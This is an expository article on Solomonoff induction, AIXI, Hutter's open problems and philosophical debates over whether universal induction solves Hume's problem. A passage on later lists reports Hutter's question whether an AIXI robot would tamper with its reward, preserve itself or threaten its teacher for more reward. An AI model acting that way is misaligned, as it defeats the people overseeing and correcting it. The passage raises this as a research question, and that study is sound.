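# Open problems in universal induction and universal artificial intelligence

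## Solomonoff prediction, AIXI and the published lists of open problems

Universal artificial intelligence is the mathematical theory of an agent that can learn to act well in any computable environment. It builds on two older theories. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, worked out how to predict a sequence without knowing what produces it. A few years earlier Richard Bellman had shown how to choose a series of actions when the behaviour of the world is known. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University and Google DeepMind, combined them in 2000 to define an agent called AIXI.

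AIXI defines the best that a learning agent could do with unlimited computing time. No computer can run it, but it is exact enough to prove theorems about, so it attracts people who want to reason about AI systems far more capable than today's. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists 28 unsolved problems in the theory. To understand most of them, a reader needs to know how the theory measures simplicity, how it turns that measure into probabilities and how an agent uses those probabilities.

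### Measuring simplicity

Fix a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program p. A string of a million ones has a small K, because a short program with a loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand compresses by more than ten bits.

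K depends on the choice of U, called the "reference machine". Swapping one universal machine for another changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This constant matters little for long strings but can dominate K for short ones.

K is also incomputable. If a program could compute it, a slightly longer program could search for the first number with a complexity of at least a million bits and print it. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the number would have a short description, which is a contradiction. One can still approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and noting the shortest that has printed x so far, but one cannot tell when the last improvement has come.

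Several of the open problems depend on how far a quantity is from being computable. In the course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter orders the levels of computability roughly as follows.

- **Computable:** a program delivers the value to any accuracy on request.
- **Lower semicomputable:** a program produces rising estimates that converge on the value, with no indication of how far they still have to go. (K is the mirror image, since its estimates fall.)
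- **Limit-computable:** a program's guesses settle on the right value, perhaps after moving up and down, and give no signal that they have settled.

Whether a given program ever halts is a limit-computable question. Guess "no", run the program, and change the guess if it stops.

### The universal prior

Now let U read coin flips in place of a written program. Solomonoff's universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The machine has to be of a kind that reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, so that it can go on printing for ever. As a sum over programs,

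M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where p runs over the programs that print something beginning with x and that U has just finished reading when it prints the last symbol of x. A program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Strings with short descriptions therefore get high probability, and M(x) is close to 2^(−K(x)).

The same prior has a second form, equal to the first up to a constant factor:

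M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

This time the sum runs over every lower semicomputable way ν of assigning probabilities to strings, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. In this form, M is an ordinary Bayesian mixture that includes every hypothesis a program could express and gives simpler ones more weight.

Prediction is conditioning. The probability that y comes next after x is M(xy)/M(x). A toy machine shows the arithmetic. Suppose that only four sorts of program print 010101 first:

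| Program | Bits read so far | Weight (units of 2^−14) | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| Copy the rest of the input to the output | 4 + 6 | 16 | 0 or 1, half each |
| Print 010101, then nothing more | 12 | 4 | none |
| Print 010101, then ones for ever | 14 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 85. A further 0 has weight 64 + 8 = 72, so its probability is 72/85, or about 0.85. A further 1 has weight 9 and probability 0.11. If the string continues with 01, the last two programs drop out, and the probability of another 0 after that rises to 66/68, or 0.97.

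The first two probabilities sum to less than one because the remaining 4/85 belongs to the program that stops producing output. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities in which the continuations of a string may together have less probability than the string itself. M and every ν in the mixture are semimeasures. Normalisation removes the shortfall by rescaling the probabilities at each step, which here gives 72/81 and 9/81. M is lower semicomputable, but the normalised prior is only limit-computable, because a ratio of two rising estimates can rise or fall. The same is true of the plain conditional probability M(xy)/M(x).

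If a program of k bits prints an infinite sequence, the probability M gives to anything other than the true next symbol, summed over the whole sequence, is at most k ln 2. If the k bits are a description in a language other than the reference machine's, the bound also includes a constant that depends on that machine. For k = 100, the bound is about 69 without the constant. A cruder bound is easy to check. Someone who always bets on the symbol with the highest probability under M makes at most k wrong bets, because each wrong bet at least halves the probability M has given to the string so far, and that probability can never fall below 2^(−k).

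The bound limits M's total error but not when the errors occur. Hutter notes that at step t, M still gives a wrong symbol a probability of at least roughly 2^(−K(t)). This is relatively large when t has a short description, as one million does, so some of the errors come late. When the data are random and generated by a computable probability distribution, M's predictions likewise converge to the true probabilities.

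### The AIXI agent

A predictor only watches. An agent acts, and what it does changes what it sees next. In each cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. The environment is whatever answers the actions, described by probabilities that may depend on the whole history. A policy is the agent's side of the exchange, a rule that gives the next action (or a probability for each action) from the history so far. If the agent lives for m cycles, AIXI chooses

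aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

with the variable of each operator in round brackets after it. The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

1. The innermost sum runs over the programs q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, produce exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Each q is a possible environment, and its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)). This is M again, with actions as an extra input. Programs that contradict the past have dropped out, and that is all the learning AIXI does.
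2. The square bracket is the reward still to come along one possible future.
3. The outer sums and maxima alternate, because the agent will see each percept before it picks the next action. Starting from the last cycle, the formula averages over what the environment may do and takes the best action in reply, back to the present.
4. "arg max" returns the action that achieves the best value.

Suppose the agent is in the last cycle of its life and two programs still fit the history. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever. The other is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 3 for pulling the right lever. Left scores 2^(−10) and right scores 3 × 2^(−12), which is three quarters as much, so AIXI pulls left. AIXI would pull right if the longer program gave a reward of 5.

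In one formulation, AIXI is the agent that maximises expected future reward under a universal mixture of all lower semicomputable environments ν, with weights 2^(−K(ν)). Hutter describes its actions as limit-computable. This holds as long as one action is strictly best. If actions tie exactly, successive guesses at the best action could alternate forever.

Ignoring computing time makes chess trivial, because a sufficiently large search settles every position. Hutter argues that it does not make driving a car or surviving in the wild trivial, because nobody has a precise statement of those problems, and AIXI is meant to supply one. How far it succeeds depends on how one defines "optimal". By construction, no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal mixture, but Genewein and colleagues point out that another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

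### The 28 problems of 2009

Hutter thought that the key questions about prediction had mostly been answered by then, but that many of those about agents had not. Even so, twelve of the 28 items concern induction. About half of these are old puzzles from the philosophy of science that he believed Solomonoff's theory could already handle. The remaining work on them was largely to persuade people, by writing at least one accessible article on each puzzle.

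The labels below are his. Group 4 concerns induction, group 5 the optimality of AIXI, group 6 its uniqueness and group 7 the definition of intelligence. There is no item 5e. The last two columns give his rankings of the items by importance and by difficulty, where 1 is the most important or the hardest.

| Item | Question | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | How can evidence confirm "all ravens are black" if the prior gives it probability zero? | 12 | 26 |
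| 4b | Does a non-black thing that is not a raven confirm that ravens are black? | 6 | 4 |
| 4c | Why prefer "green" to "green until 2020, then blue"? | 13 | 10 |
| 4d | Which priors on infinite hypothesis classes survive a change of parameters? | 14 | 20 |
| 4e | Can facts known before a theory existed confirm it? | 15 | 27 |
| 4f | How does the theory compare with Carnap's and Laplace's, and how should it use prior knowledge? | 7 | 21 |
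| 4g | Does M predict the regular bits of an otherwise incomputable sequence? | 16 | 11 |
| 4h | Which universal machines are "natural"? | 2 | 1 |
| 4i | Can a universal semimeasure converge on every individually random sequence, and how fast do the substitutes for M converge? | 26 | 5 |
| 4j | What changes with other classes of semimeasures and other notions of convergence? | 22 | 17 |
| 4k | Do the lower bounds on M's errors survive normalisation? | 27 | 22 |
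| 4l | Does AIXI predict sequences as well as M does? | 8 | 6 |
| 5a | What should "universally optimal" mean? | 4 | 12 |
| 5b | What value can AIXI guarantee in restricted classes of environments? | 23 | 7 |
| 5c | If some policy has a desirable property, does a Bayesian agent have it too? | 17 | 13 |
| 5d | Can one prove that AIXI is creative, draws analogies, plans and so on? | 9 | 23 |
| 5f | How fast do AIXI's beliefs converge as it looks further ahead? | 10 | 15 |
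| 5g | How does it compare with standard reinforcement learning algorithms? | 20 | 28 |
| 5h | Do the theorems still hold with the present moment as the starting point? | 21 | 18 |
| 5i | How well does AIXI cope with complex but irrelevant observations? | 11 | 16 |
| 5j | Can agents learn each other's behaviour (the grain of truth problem)? | 1 | 3 |
| 6a | Does the theory of expert advice lead to a rival of AIXI? | 18 | 8 |
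| 6b | What if the prior covers the agent's own actions too? | 19 | 14 |
| 6c | Which axioms characterise AIXI? | 24 | 2 |
| 6d | How much depends on the horizon and other parameters? | 28 | 24 |
| 7a | How does the AIXI-inspired measure of intelligence relate to other tests? | 25 | 19 |
| 7b | Is there a version of that measure that a computer can run? | 3 | 9 |
| 7c | What do experiments with such a version show? | 5 | 25 |

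The problem Hutter ranked first, 5j, concerns the "grain of truth" condition, which requires an agent's prior to give positive probability to the environment it is really in. AIXI's guarantees assume this condition, but it fails when two AIXIs play the same game. Each is then part of the other's environment, and because AIXI is incomputable, neither has the other among its hypotheses, so the theorems no longer apply. Hutter wrote that a satisfactory solution should be worth a Nobel prize or a Turing award. He ranked natural machines (4h) second because the arbitrary constant from the choice of machine appears in nearly every result in the field, and removing it would answer one of the two main criticisms of algorithmic information theory.

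Selected bits (4g) came sixteenth, although the pattern is easy to see. Every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Dependence on the horizon and other parameters (6d) came last. Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of them but had no proof.

The rankings are only modestly reliable. Hutter called them rough estimates, and they do not quite agree with his own text. In discussing optimality, he says 5a is likely the hardest question in its group, but his difficulty ranking puts 5j and 5b, from the same group, ahead of it. The rankings are most useful as a record of what Hutter, the theory's inventor, expected in 2009.

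The list does not cover whether such an agent would be safe, where its reward comes from, or what happens if the agent can gain access to the source, and this omission stands out today. In the formula, the reward arrives with the observation. The paper comes closest to these questions in a closing remark that the social benefit depends on benevolent use.

### Later lists

*Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2010) gives a shorter list that keeps the three themes of induction, universal agents and the definition of intelligence. It puts more emphasis on the choice of machine, which Hutter calls the most important open problem in algorithmic randomness. He argues that a unique best machine would make inductive inference fully objective, but he thinks progress will need a conceptual breakthrough.

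Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, adds safety to the open problems. He calls universal prediction "essentially closed" but still wants stronger optimality results for AIXI. He then imagines a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI and released into society, and asks whether it would tamper with its reward system, preserve itself, threaten its teacher for more reward or turn out friendly. He guesses briefly at some of the answers, suggesting that tampering is unlikely because it would lead to death and so to little reward in the long run. That argument assumes a good deal about the robot's environment, and Hutter says that most of the questions are unexplored and that some need rigorous study before anyone risks the experiment.

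The course slides, which cite work from as late as 2016, add two items to the agenda: how to discount future rewards, and agents with bodies, for which the line between internal and external reward is unclear. The first is similar to the item that ranked last in 2009. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) has one chapter on settings with several agents and another on the safety of general AI, but none on open problems.

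Researchers working on foundations now ask questions that the 2009 list barely touched. These include exactly how incomputable AIXI is, how to define an expected value under a semimeasure, where the total probability can be less than one, and how the theory changes if the agent maximises a utility function over histories or world states instead of a reward signal. They also ask whether the agent can be part of the world it models. AIXI as defined cannot, because it is incomputable and its class of environments contains only computable ones, as Genewein and colleagues explain.

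Many of these questions start out vague. Hutter describes the usual way to make progress, which is to write a definition that resembles the intuitive idea, state a conjecture in its terms, prove or refute it, and repeat. A problem that has been through this process can end in one of four states. It is solved if a theorem establishes what was sought. It has a negative answer if a proof shows that what was sought is impossible. It is reformulated if researchers have settled a neighbouring question, usually by weakening a requirement or changing a definition. Otherwise it has stalled. Reformulated problems need the most care, because a theorem about the new question is easy to mistake for an answer to the old one.

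## Does Solomonoff's theory solve the problem of induction?

The sun has risen every day so far, and people expect it to rise tomorrow. In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies such expectations. Logic alone does not, since a morning without a sunrise involves no contradiction. The fact that these expectations have usually come true does not justify them either, because using it as a justification assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which is the point at issue. Hume concluded that people reason inductively out of habit and cannot do otherwise.

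Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the reply that has become the establishment view among Bayesians. On this view, rationality requires a person's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability and to change by conditioning on the evidence, but it does not dictate the prior. Induction is therefore justified only relative to a prior, and the prior contains assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. For example, someone who gives every binary sequence of length 1,000 the same probability obeys the laws of probability but learns nothing from the evidence, and will still give even odds on the last symbol after seeing 999 ones in a row.

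Hutter (2007) argues in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that Solomonoff's universal prior fills the gap. It spreads probability evenly over the inputs to a universal machine instead of over the sequences themselves, so the short program that prints ones forever soon outweighs the alternatives. He also argues that this prior solves several puzzles that earlier priors could not. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) make the same case for a wider audience in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. The puzzles are items 4a to 4f on the 2009 list, where Hutter admitted that working out his arguments in full might even expose a flaw in the theory.

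### The zero prior

Item 4a asks how evidence can support "all ravens are black". Suppose that each raven is black with the same unknown probability θ, and that all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start. Laplace's rule of succession follows: after s black ravens among n, the next is black with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). If all n were black, the probability that the next k are black too is

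(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

After 100 black ravens, the next one is black with probability 101/102. The probability that the next 100 are all black is only 101/201, and for the next 10,000 it is about 1%. The probability that all future ravens are black is zero, however many black ones have been seen. This is because "all ravens are black" means that θ, the probability that a raven is black, is exactly 1, and a single point on a continuous scale has prior probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a finite factor, so the posterior probability is also zero.

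The philosopher Patrick Maher proposed avoiding this problem by assuming a finite number of ravens. Rathmanner and Hutter calculate that if there are a million ravens and the first thousand are all black, the probability that the rest are black is about 0.1%. Another option is to settle for a weaker claim, such as "at least 99% of ravens are black", which reaches a probability of 0.99996 after a thousand black ravens. Hutter finds this option unattractive because statements about all ravens would still have no usable probability.

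His remedy is to give θ = 1 some weight w of its own and spread the rest evenly. After n black ravens, the probability that all ravens are black is w(n + 1)/(w(n + 1) + 1 − w).

| Black ravens seen | w = 1/2 | w = 2^(−10) | w = 2^(−20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.49 |

A single white raven reduces the probability that all ravens are black to zero and leaves the person with Laplace's rule again. But values other than θ = 1 also need some weight, such as 1/2 for a fair coin and 1/6 for a die. Hutter therefore gives every computable θ the weight 2^(−K(θ)), which is possible because there are only countably many of them.

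Solomonoff's theory solves the zero prior problem as posed, but the amount of evidence the hypothesis needs depends on the reference machine. The machine determines the number of bits in the description of θ = 1, and each extra bit doubles the number of ravens required.

The full prior M also drops the assumption that ravens are independent draws, and as a result it is surprisingly slow to confirm that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, show that if a computable source never produces a non-black raven, the belief that all ravens are black tends to 1, but on a computable sequence the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. This is due to hypotheses such as "black up to raven number 10^100, then white". That number has a short description, so the hypothesis has a fair amount of weight,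 and seeing a million black ravens does not reduce it. Such hypotheses hardly affect predictions about the next few ravens.

### Hempel's ravens

Carl Hempel's paradox, item 4b, starts from two principles that seem reasonable. Jean Nicod's criterion is that seeing an F that is a G raises the probability that all Fs are Gs. The equivalence condition is that evidence for a hypothesis also supports any logically equivalent hypothesis. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green apple is a non-black non-raven, so the two principles imply that seeing one supports the claim that all ravens are black.

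Many Bayesians accept the conclusion but argue that the support is tiny, because non-black things far outnumber ravens. Rathmanner and Hutter favour this answer. They imagine a bucket in which only 1% of the blocks are square, where a red square block is much better evidence for "all square blocks are red" than another blue triangle. They believed that Solomonoff's theory might give the same result but said that nobody had proved it.

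Leike and Hutter instead reject Nicod's criterion. They cite an example by the statistician I. J. Good, in which there are two possible worlds. One has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and the other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random turns out to be a black raven. That draw is about ten times as likely in the second world, so if the two worlds were equally likely at first, the probability that all ravens are black drops from 1/2 to about 1/11.

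A universal prior can behave in the same way. Suppose almost all the weight lies on three hypotheses about a series of observations: non-black non-ravens forever (1/2), black ravens forever (1/4), and one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever (just under 1/4). The first two imply that all ravens are black, so belief in that claim starts at about 75%. Observing a black raven refutes the first hypothesis, and belief falls to about 50%. Leike and Hutter mix in a little of M to make this a universal prior for some machine.

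Their general theorems hold for every machine. Take the programs that have printed the history so far, and sort them by how they relate to the hypothesis H, that all ravens are black, and to the next observation:

- A is the weight of the programs that agree with H and that the observation refutes.
- B is the weight of those that contradict H and that the observation refutes.
- C and D are the weights of the survivors that agree with H and contradict it.
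- E is the weight of programs that print nothing more. They count in favour of H, since a string that ends without a non-black raven contains none.

The odds on H move from (A + C + E) : (B + D) to C : D, so belief in H falls exactly when D(A + E) > BC.

Suppose that the observations form a computable sequence with no non-black raven in it. At step t, A and B are both about 2^(−K(t)), C stays above some fixed value, and D tends to zero. Under the normalised prior, E is zero by construction, so from some point on BC is larger and every observation raises belief in H. Belief in H therefore falls only finitely often. Under the unnormalised M it falls infinitely often, even if every observation is a black raven. Leike and Hutter prove this with a program that copies the sequence but, from a simple position n onwards, prints each symbol only after finding a short description of its position. It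 stalls at the first position without one. The program specifies only n, so it is much shorter than one that has to specify the position where it stalls, and this makes E large enough to lower belief in H.

The infinitely many violations therefore come from the semimeasure's shortfall. Some programs stop producing observations, and M counts these as support for H until a new observation refutes them. Normalisation does not remove every violation. If something other than a black raven turns up infinitely often, there are still steps at which a black raven would have lowered belief in H, and on some incomputable sequences belief falls infinitely often under the normalised prior too. Leike and Hutter's method does not settle what happens for random data, which is closer to what a birdwatcher sees. All the terms shrink at the same rate, so whether belief in H rises or falls depends on the choice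 of universal machine and on chance.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Solomonoff induction avoids the raven paradox, but this conclusion is too strong. Their own theorem for the normalised prior implies that, late enough in a computable sequence, every observation raises belief in H, the hypothesis that all ravens are black, even if the observation is a green apple. Their bounds also put each increase at 2^(−K(t)) up to a constant factor, whatever the object is, so they do not show that ravens count for more. The theorems settle whether M obeys Nicod's criterion, but they leave open how much an apple should count.

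Good's example is the clearest independent reason to give up the criterion as a universal rule. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) goes further and argues that one can refute any rule of induction if background knowledge is unrestricted.

### Grue, parameters and old evidence

Nelson Goodman's puzzle (item 4c) compares two hypotheses, "all emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green until 2020 and blue afterwards". Until 2020 every emerald fitted both, so the evidence never changed their relative probability, and any preference for the first had to come from the prior. A prior could favour the simpler hypothesis, but which one seems simpler depends on the vocabulary. In ordinary English, only the second needs a date. If "grue" means green until 2020 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the reverse, then the second becomes "all emeralds are grue" and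 the first becomes "emeralds are grue until 2020 and bleen afterwards". Emeralds did not turn blue in 2020, but the same puzzle arises with any later date.

On a reference machine that has green and blue among its basic terms, the switching hypothesis needs extra bits to specify the date. If it needs ten, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the hypothesis that emeralds stay green. On a machine with grue and bleen built in, the advantage is reversed. Changing the machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor, so someone who starts with the grue machine makes only a bounded number of mistakes before learning that emeralds stay green. This is a real improvement on having no answer, but it does not show that green is the better starting point. The theory replaces the question of which predicates are natural with the question of which machines are natural, and Rathmanner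 and Hutter concede that there is no rigorous definition of a natural machine.

Item 4d is about the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to all possibilities when nothing favours any of them. On a continuous scale, the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. If all values of a coin's chance θ of landing heads are equally likely, the probability that θ is below 1/4 is 1/4. If all values of √θ are equally likely, that probability is 1/2. The result also depends on how one groups the possibilities. Sorting objects into black and non-black gives black an initial probability of 1/2, while sorting them into black, white and coloured gives it 1/3.

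The statistician Harold Jeffreys found a prior that is unaffected by a change of scale, but not by regrouping. Among the standard symmetric priors, only Haldane's is unaffected by every regrouping, and after a single black object it makes the next one black with certainty. Hutter shows that weights of 2^(−K(θ)) change by at most a constant factor in both cases, because a short program can translate one description into another. A ten-bit translation can still change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, so the weights are much more stable under simple changes of description than under complicated ones.

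The problem of old evidence (item 4e) is how data known before a theory was proposed can support it. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it with general relativity. If the anomaly already has probability 1, conditioning on it changes nothing, so it is unclear how it can support the new theory. It is also unclear what prior a theory should have if nobody had thought of it when the data came in. Hutter answers that the universal mixture contains every computable theory from the start, each with a weight that depends only on its complexity. A theory made to fit the anomaly must encode it, which makes the theory longer and lowers its weight.

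The penalty for theories tailored to fit the data is attractive, and applying it requires no record of who knew what when. But the original puzzle was partly about how much physicists in 1915 should have changed their beliefs when they learned of general relativity. Hutter's solution replaces that question with one about an ideal reasoner who had the theory in the mixture all along.

### Laplace, Carnap and prior knowledge

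Item 4f is about how the universal prior compares with older systems. Rudolf Carnap, who developed inductive logic in the middle of the twentieth century, generalised Laplace's rule. If a is one of several possible outcomes and has occurred nₐ times in n trials, its probability next time is (nₐ + αₐ)/(n + α), where αₐ is a constant for that outcome and α is the sum of the constants. With two outcomes and both constants equal to 1, this is Laplace's rule.

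One can compare predictors by their log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability they gave to the symbol that occurred. Laplace applied his rule to the 1,826,213 sunrises in the 5,000 years he took the Earth to have existed. He added that anyone who knew some astronomy should be far more confident of the next sunrise than the rule implies. The rule's total loss over those sunrises is about 21 bits, and it grows without limit as the run continues. If a ten-bit program prints an endless run of sunrises, M's total loss on that run never exceeds 10 bits. Hutter proves that M's expected total loss exceeds that of any computable mixture by at most a constant, even when the source of the data is incomputable.

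Prior knowledge can go before the data or on an extra input tape, and the predictor then uses complexity relative to that knowledge. Hutter illustrates how much this can matter with a million-bit picture that appears repeatedly. The general bound on M's errors is about a million, which is useless here. A sharper bound accounts for what M has already seen, and it allows only a few more errors after the first copy of the picture.

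### Putnam's diagonal argument

A more basic objection to M than how it handles evidence is that nobody can use it. Hilary Putnam made the argument in 1963 against Carnap's programme, and Sterkenburg applies it to Solomonoff's. A universal method of prediction should eventually succeed on every computable sequence, and it should be computable to count as a method, but no predictor can meet both requirements.

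The proof uses any computable predictor p of binary sequences to construct a sequence one symbol at a time. If p assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1, the next symbol is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The sequence is computable because p is, yet p never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2.

The recipe produces 101010… when applied to Laplace's rule. This sequence is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule uses only how often each symbol has occurred, so it cannot detect the alternation.

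A predictor that need not be computable can easily succeed on every computable sequence. A mixture of all computable probability distributions, with any positive weights, converges to the true distribution whenever that distribution is computable. By Putnam's argument, the mixture is itself incomputable, so it is not one of the distributions it combines.

Leonid Levin reformulated Solomonoff's theory in a way that seems to avoid this problem. A similar idea applies to programs that compute functions on the whole numbers. No program can list exactly those programs that always halt. If one could, we could write a new program that, on input i, adds 1 to the output of the i-th program on the list. The new program would always halt but would be missing from the list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that fail to halt, because there may be no output to add 1 to. Levin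 similarly allowed machines that may stop producing output. Their output probabilities are the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a program can list, and M is one of them.

This works for M(x), the probability of a whole string. Prediction needs the ratio M(xy)/M(x), which is only limit-computable. Sterkenburg has a short proof that the ratio is not lower semicomputable. Suppose we could compute rising estimates of it. We could then build a sequence by writing ones until an estimate of the probability of another 1 passes 1/2, writing a 0, and repeating. An estimate must eventually pass 1/2, because continuing with ones forever would give a computable sequence, and since the estimates only rise, the true probability must then be above 1/2 too. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 infinitely often. This contradicts the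 fact that M's predictions converge on every computable sequence.

Someone using a limit-computable predictor has to decide when to stop improving an estimate and act on it. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make it, neither a person nor a computer can follow the procedure. Admitting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods and looking for a universal one among them does not help either, because by the same kind of argument no limit-computable predictor is universal for the whole class.

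If one gives up computability and keeps only convergence, Sterkenburg sees little reason to prefer M to the plain mixture of computable distributions, which has no shortfall to interpret. Hutter prefers M because it belongs to its own class and one can at least approximate it from below. This approximation from below works for the probabilities M assigns to strings, but not for its predictions.

### What Occam's razor contributes

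Supporters often present Solomonoff's theory as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. M gives more weight to shorter programs and predicts well, so simplicity seems to lead to truth. Sterkenburg disputes this inference. The convergence proof needs only dominance, a condition that does not involve program length. M is dominant if for every ν in the class there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) ≥ c ν(x) for every string x. The total log loss of M then exceeds that of ν by at most log(1/c).

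We can number the lower semicomputable semimeasures in any order that a program can generate, and give the i-th the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The mixture still dominates them all and still converges, although the order need not reflect simplicity. Similarly, if the machine reads flips of a biased coin instead of a fair one, a program's probability no longer depends on its length alone. Sterkenburg's representation theorem shows that, under minor technical conditions, all these constructions produce the same class of predictors, so a mixture with any computable weights is also the fair-coin prior of some universal machine.

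Hutter argues for the simplicity weights by comparing them with any other weights that a program of k bits can compute. The weight 2^(−K(ν)) is never smaller than the rival weight by more than a factor of about 2^k, so no such rival can give much better error bounds. This is a good reason to use the simplicity weights for a restricted class such as biased coins. For the full class, the argument is weaker than it seems, because M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M therefore appears somewhere in the arbitrary list above, and the arbitrary mixture can do worse than M only by a constant. On a short sequence, that constant may have a large effect on the predictions, but so may the choice of machine.

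Sterkenburg has the stronger argument in this dispute. The theory shows that a learner should give every hypothesis some weight, but not that hypotheses that are short in a particular language are more likely to be true.

### Approximations and meta-induction

Defenders respond to the objection that M is incomputable by calling it a gold standard to aim for, even though it can never be reached. Hutter points to practical descendants that have worked well in many applications, such as file compressors and the minimum description length principle, which picks the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. He responds to the objection that M depends on the choice of machine partly by adding background knowledge, since a long enough record makes the differences between reasonable machines matter less.

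*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, a 2023 paper by the philosopher Sven Neth, argues that the usual defences are incompatible. As Sterkenburg summarises it, defenders deal with incomputability by using computable approximations, and with dependence on the choice of machine by noting that different versions of M agree in the limit when the data have a computable source. But this agreement is guaranteed only for M itself, so two computable approximations may disagree forever. Hutter's appeal to background knowledge eases the problem for a given body of data, but it does not restore the guarantee.

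Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate M rules out almost nothing, because for any computable predictor one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make it count as an approximation. He applies this argument to a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that are simple as measured by a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg regards the result as interesting evidence about one particular bias, but thinks that calling this bias an approximation of the universal prior explains nothing further. He thinks researchers would do better to ask which data suit the bias.

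Another response to Hume uses the mathematics of mixtures to defend a weaker claim. Hans Reichenbach had argued that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but that one might prove it succeeds if any method does. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Gerhard Schurz develops a related idea called meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of prediction methods. Sterkenburg traces its core to results on prediction with expert advice. In a simple case of these results, a mixture starts with equal weights on eight predictors and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the predictors succeed or fail. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best predictor by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This again follows from dominance, because the mixture always gives a string at least one eighth of the probability that the best predictor gives it.

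This guarantee requires no assumptions about nature, and if the eight predictors are computable then so is the mixture. But it doesn't ensure that any of the eight is good, and if all of them predict badly, the mixture may too. M offers the same kind of guarantee against an infinite pool that includes every computable predictor, so a defender can fairly describe it as meta-induction taken to its limit. Putnam's argument shows that a predictor with a guarantee this broad cannot be computable.

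### What would count as a solution

Hutter and Rathmanner define a solution as a formal account of ideal inference that covers every computable source and handles the classical puzzles. By that standard the problem is mostly solved, and the main thing missing is a principled choice of machine. Sterkenburg wants a universal method that could be carried out at least in principle. Putnam's theorem shows that no such method exists, so by this standard the problem cannot be solved. The establishment Bayesians expected this and would be satisfied with a clear statement of what each learner assumes and where those assumptions hold. Schurz requires a proof that a usable method does nearly as well as the best method available, and theorems of this kind already exist for finite pools of methods.

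The convergence theorem assumes that the source of the data is computable, and Hume would still want a reason to believe that. Hutter replies that an uncomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, in the version that says a Turing machine can compute anything nature does. The evidence for that version is itself inductive: nobody has found an exception so far.

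## Which universal machine should define simplicity?

A program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another, so the universal prior is a family of priors, one for each machine. Hutter ranked finding a natural one (item 4h) as the hardest problem on his list. Researchers who don't worry about the choice of machine usually cite the invariance theorem.

### What the theorem guarantees

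Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can imitate any machine, there is a string x such that U, given x followed by any program p, prints exactly what V prints when given p. Write c for the length of the shortest such x. If p is the shortest program for a string s on V, then x followed by p is a program for s on U. Therefore

K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c

Swapping the machines gives the reverse inequality with another constant. The same reasoning applies to the prior. Every input p for V has a counterpart on U that is c bits longer, so M_U(s) ≥ 2^(−c) M_V(s). The constants depend on the two machines but not on s.

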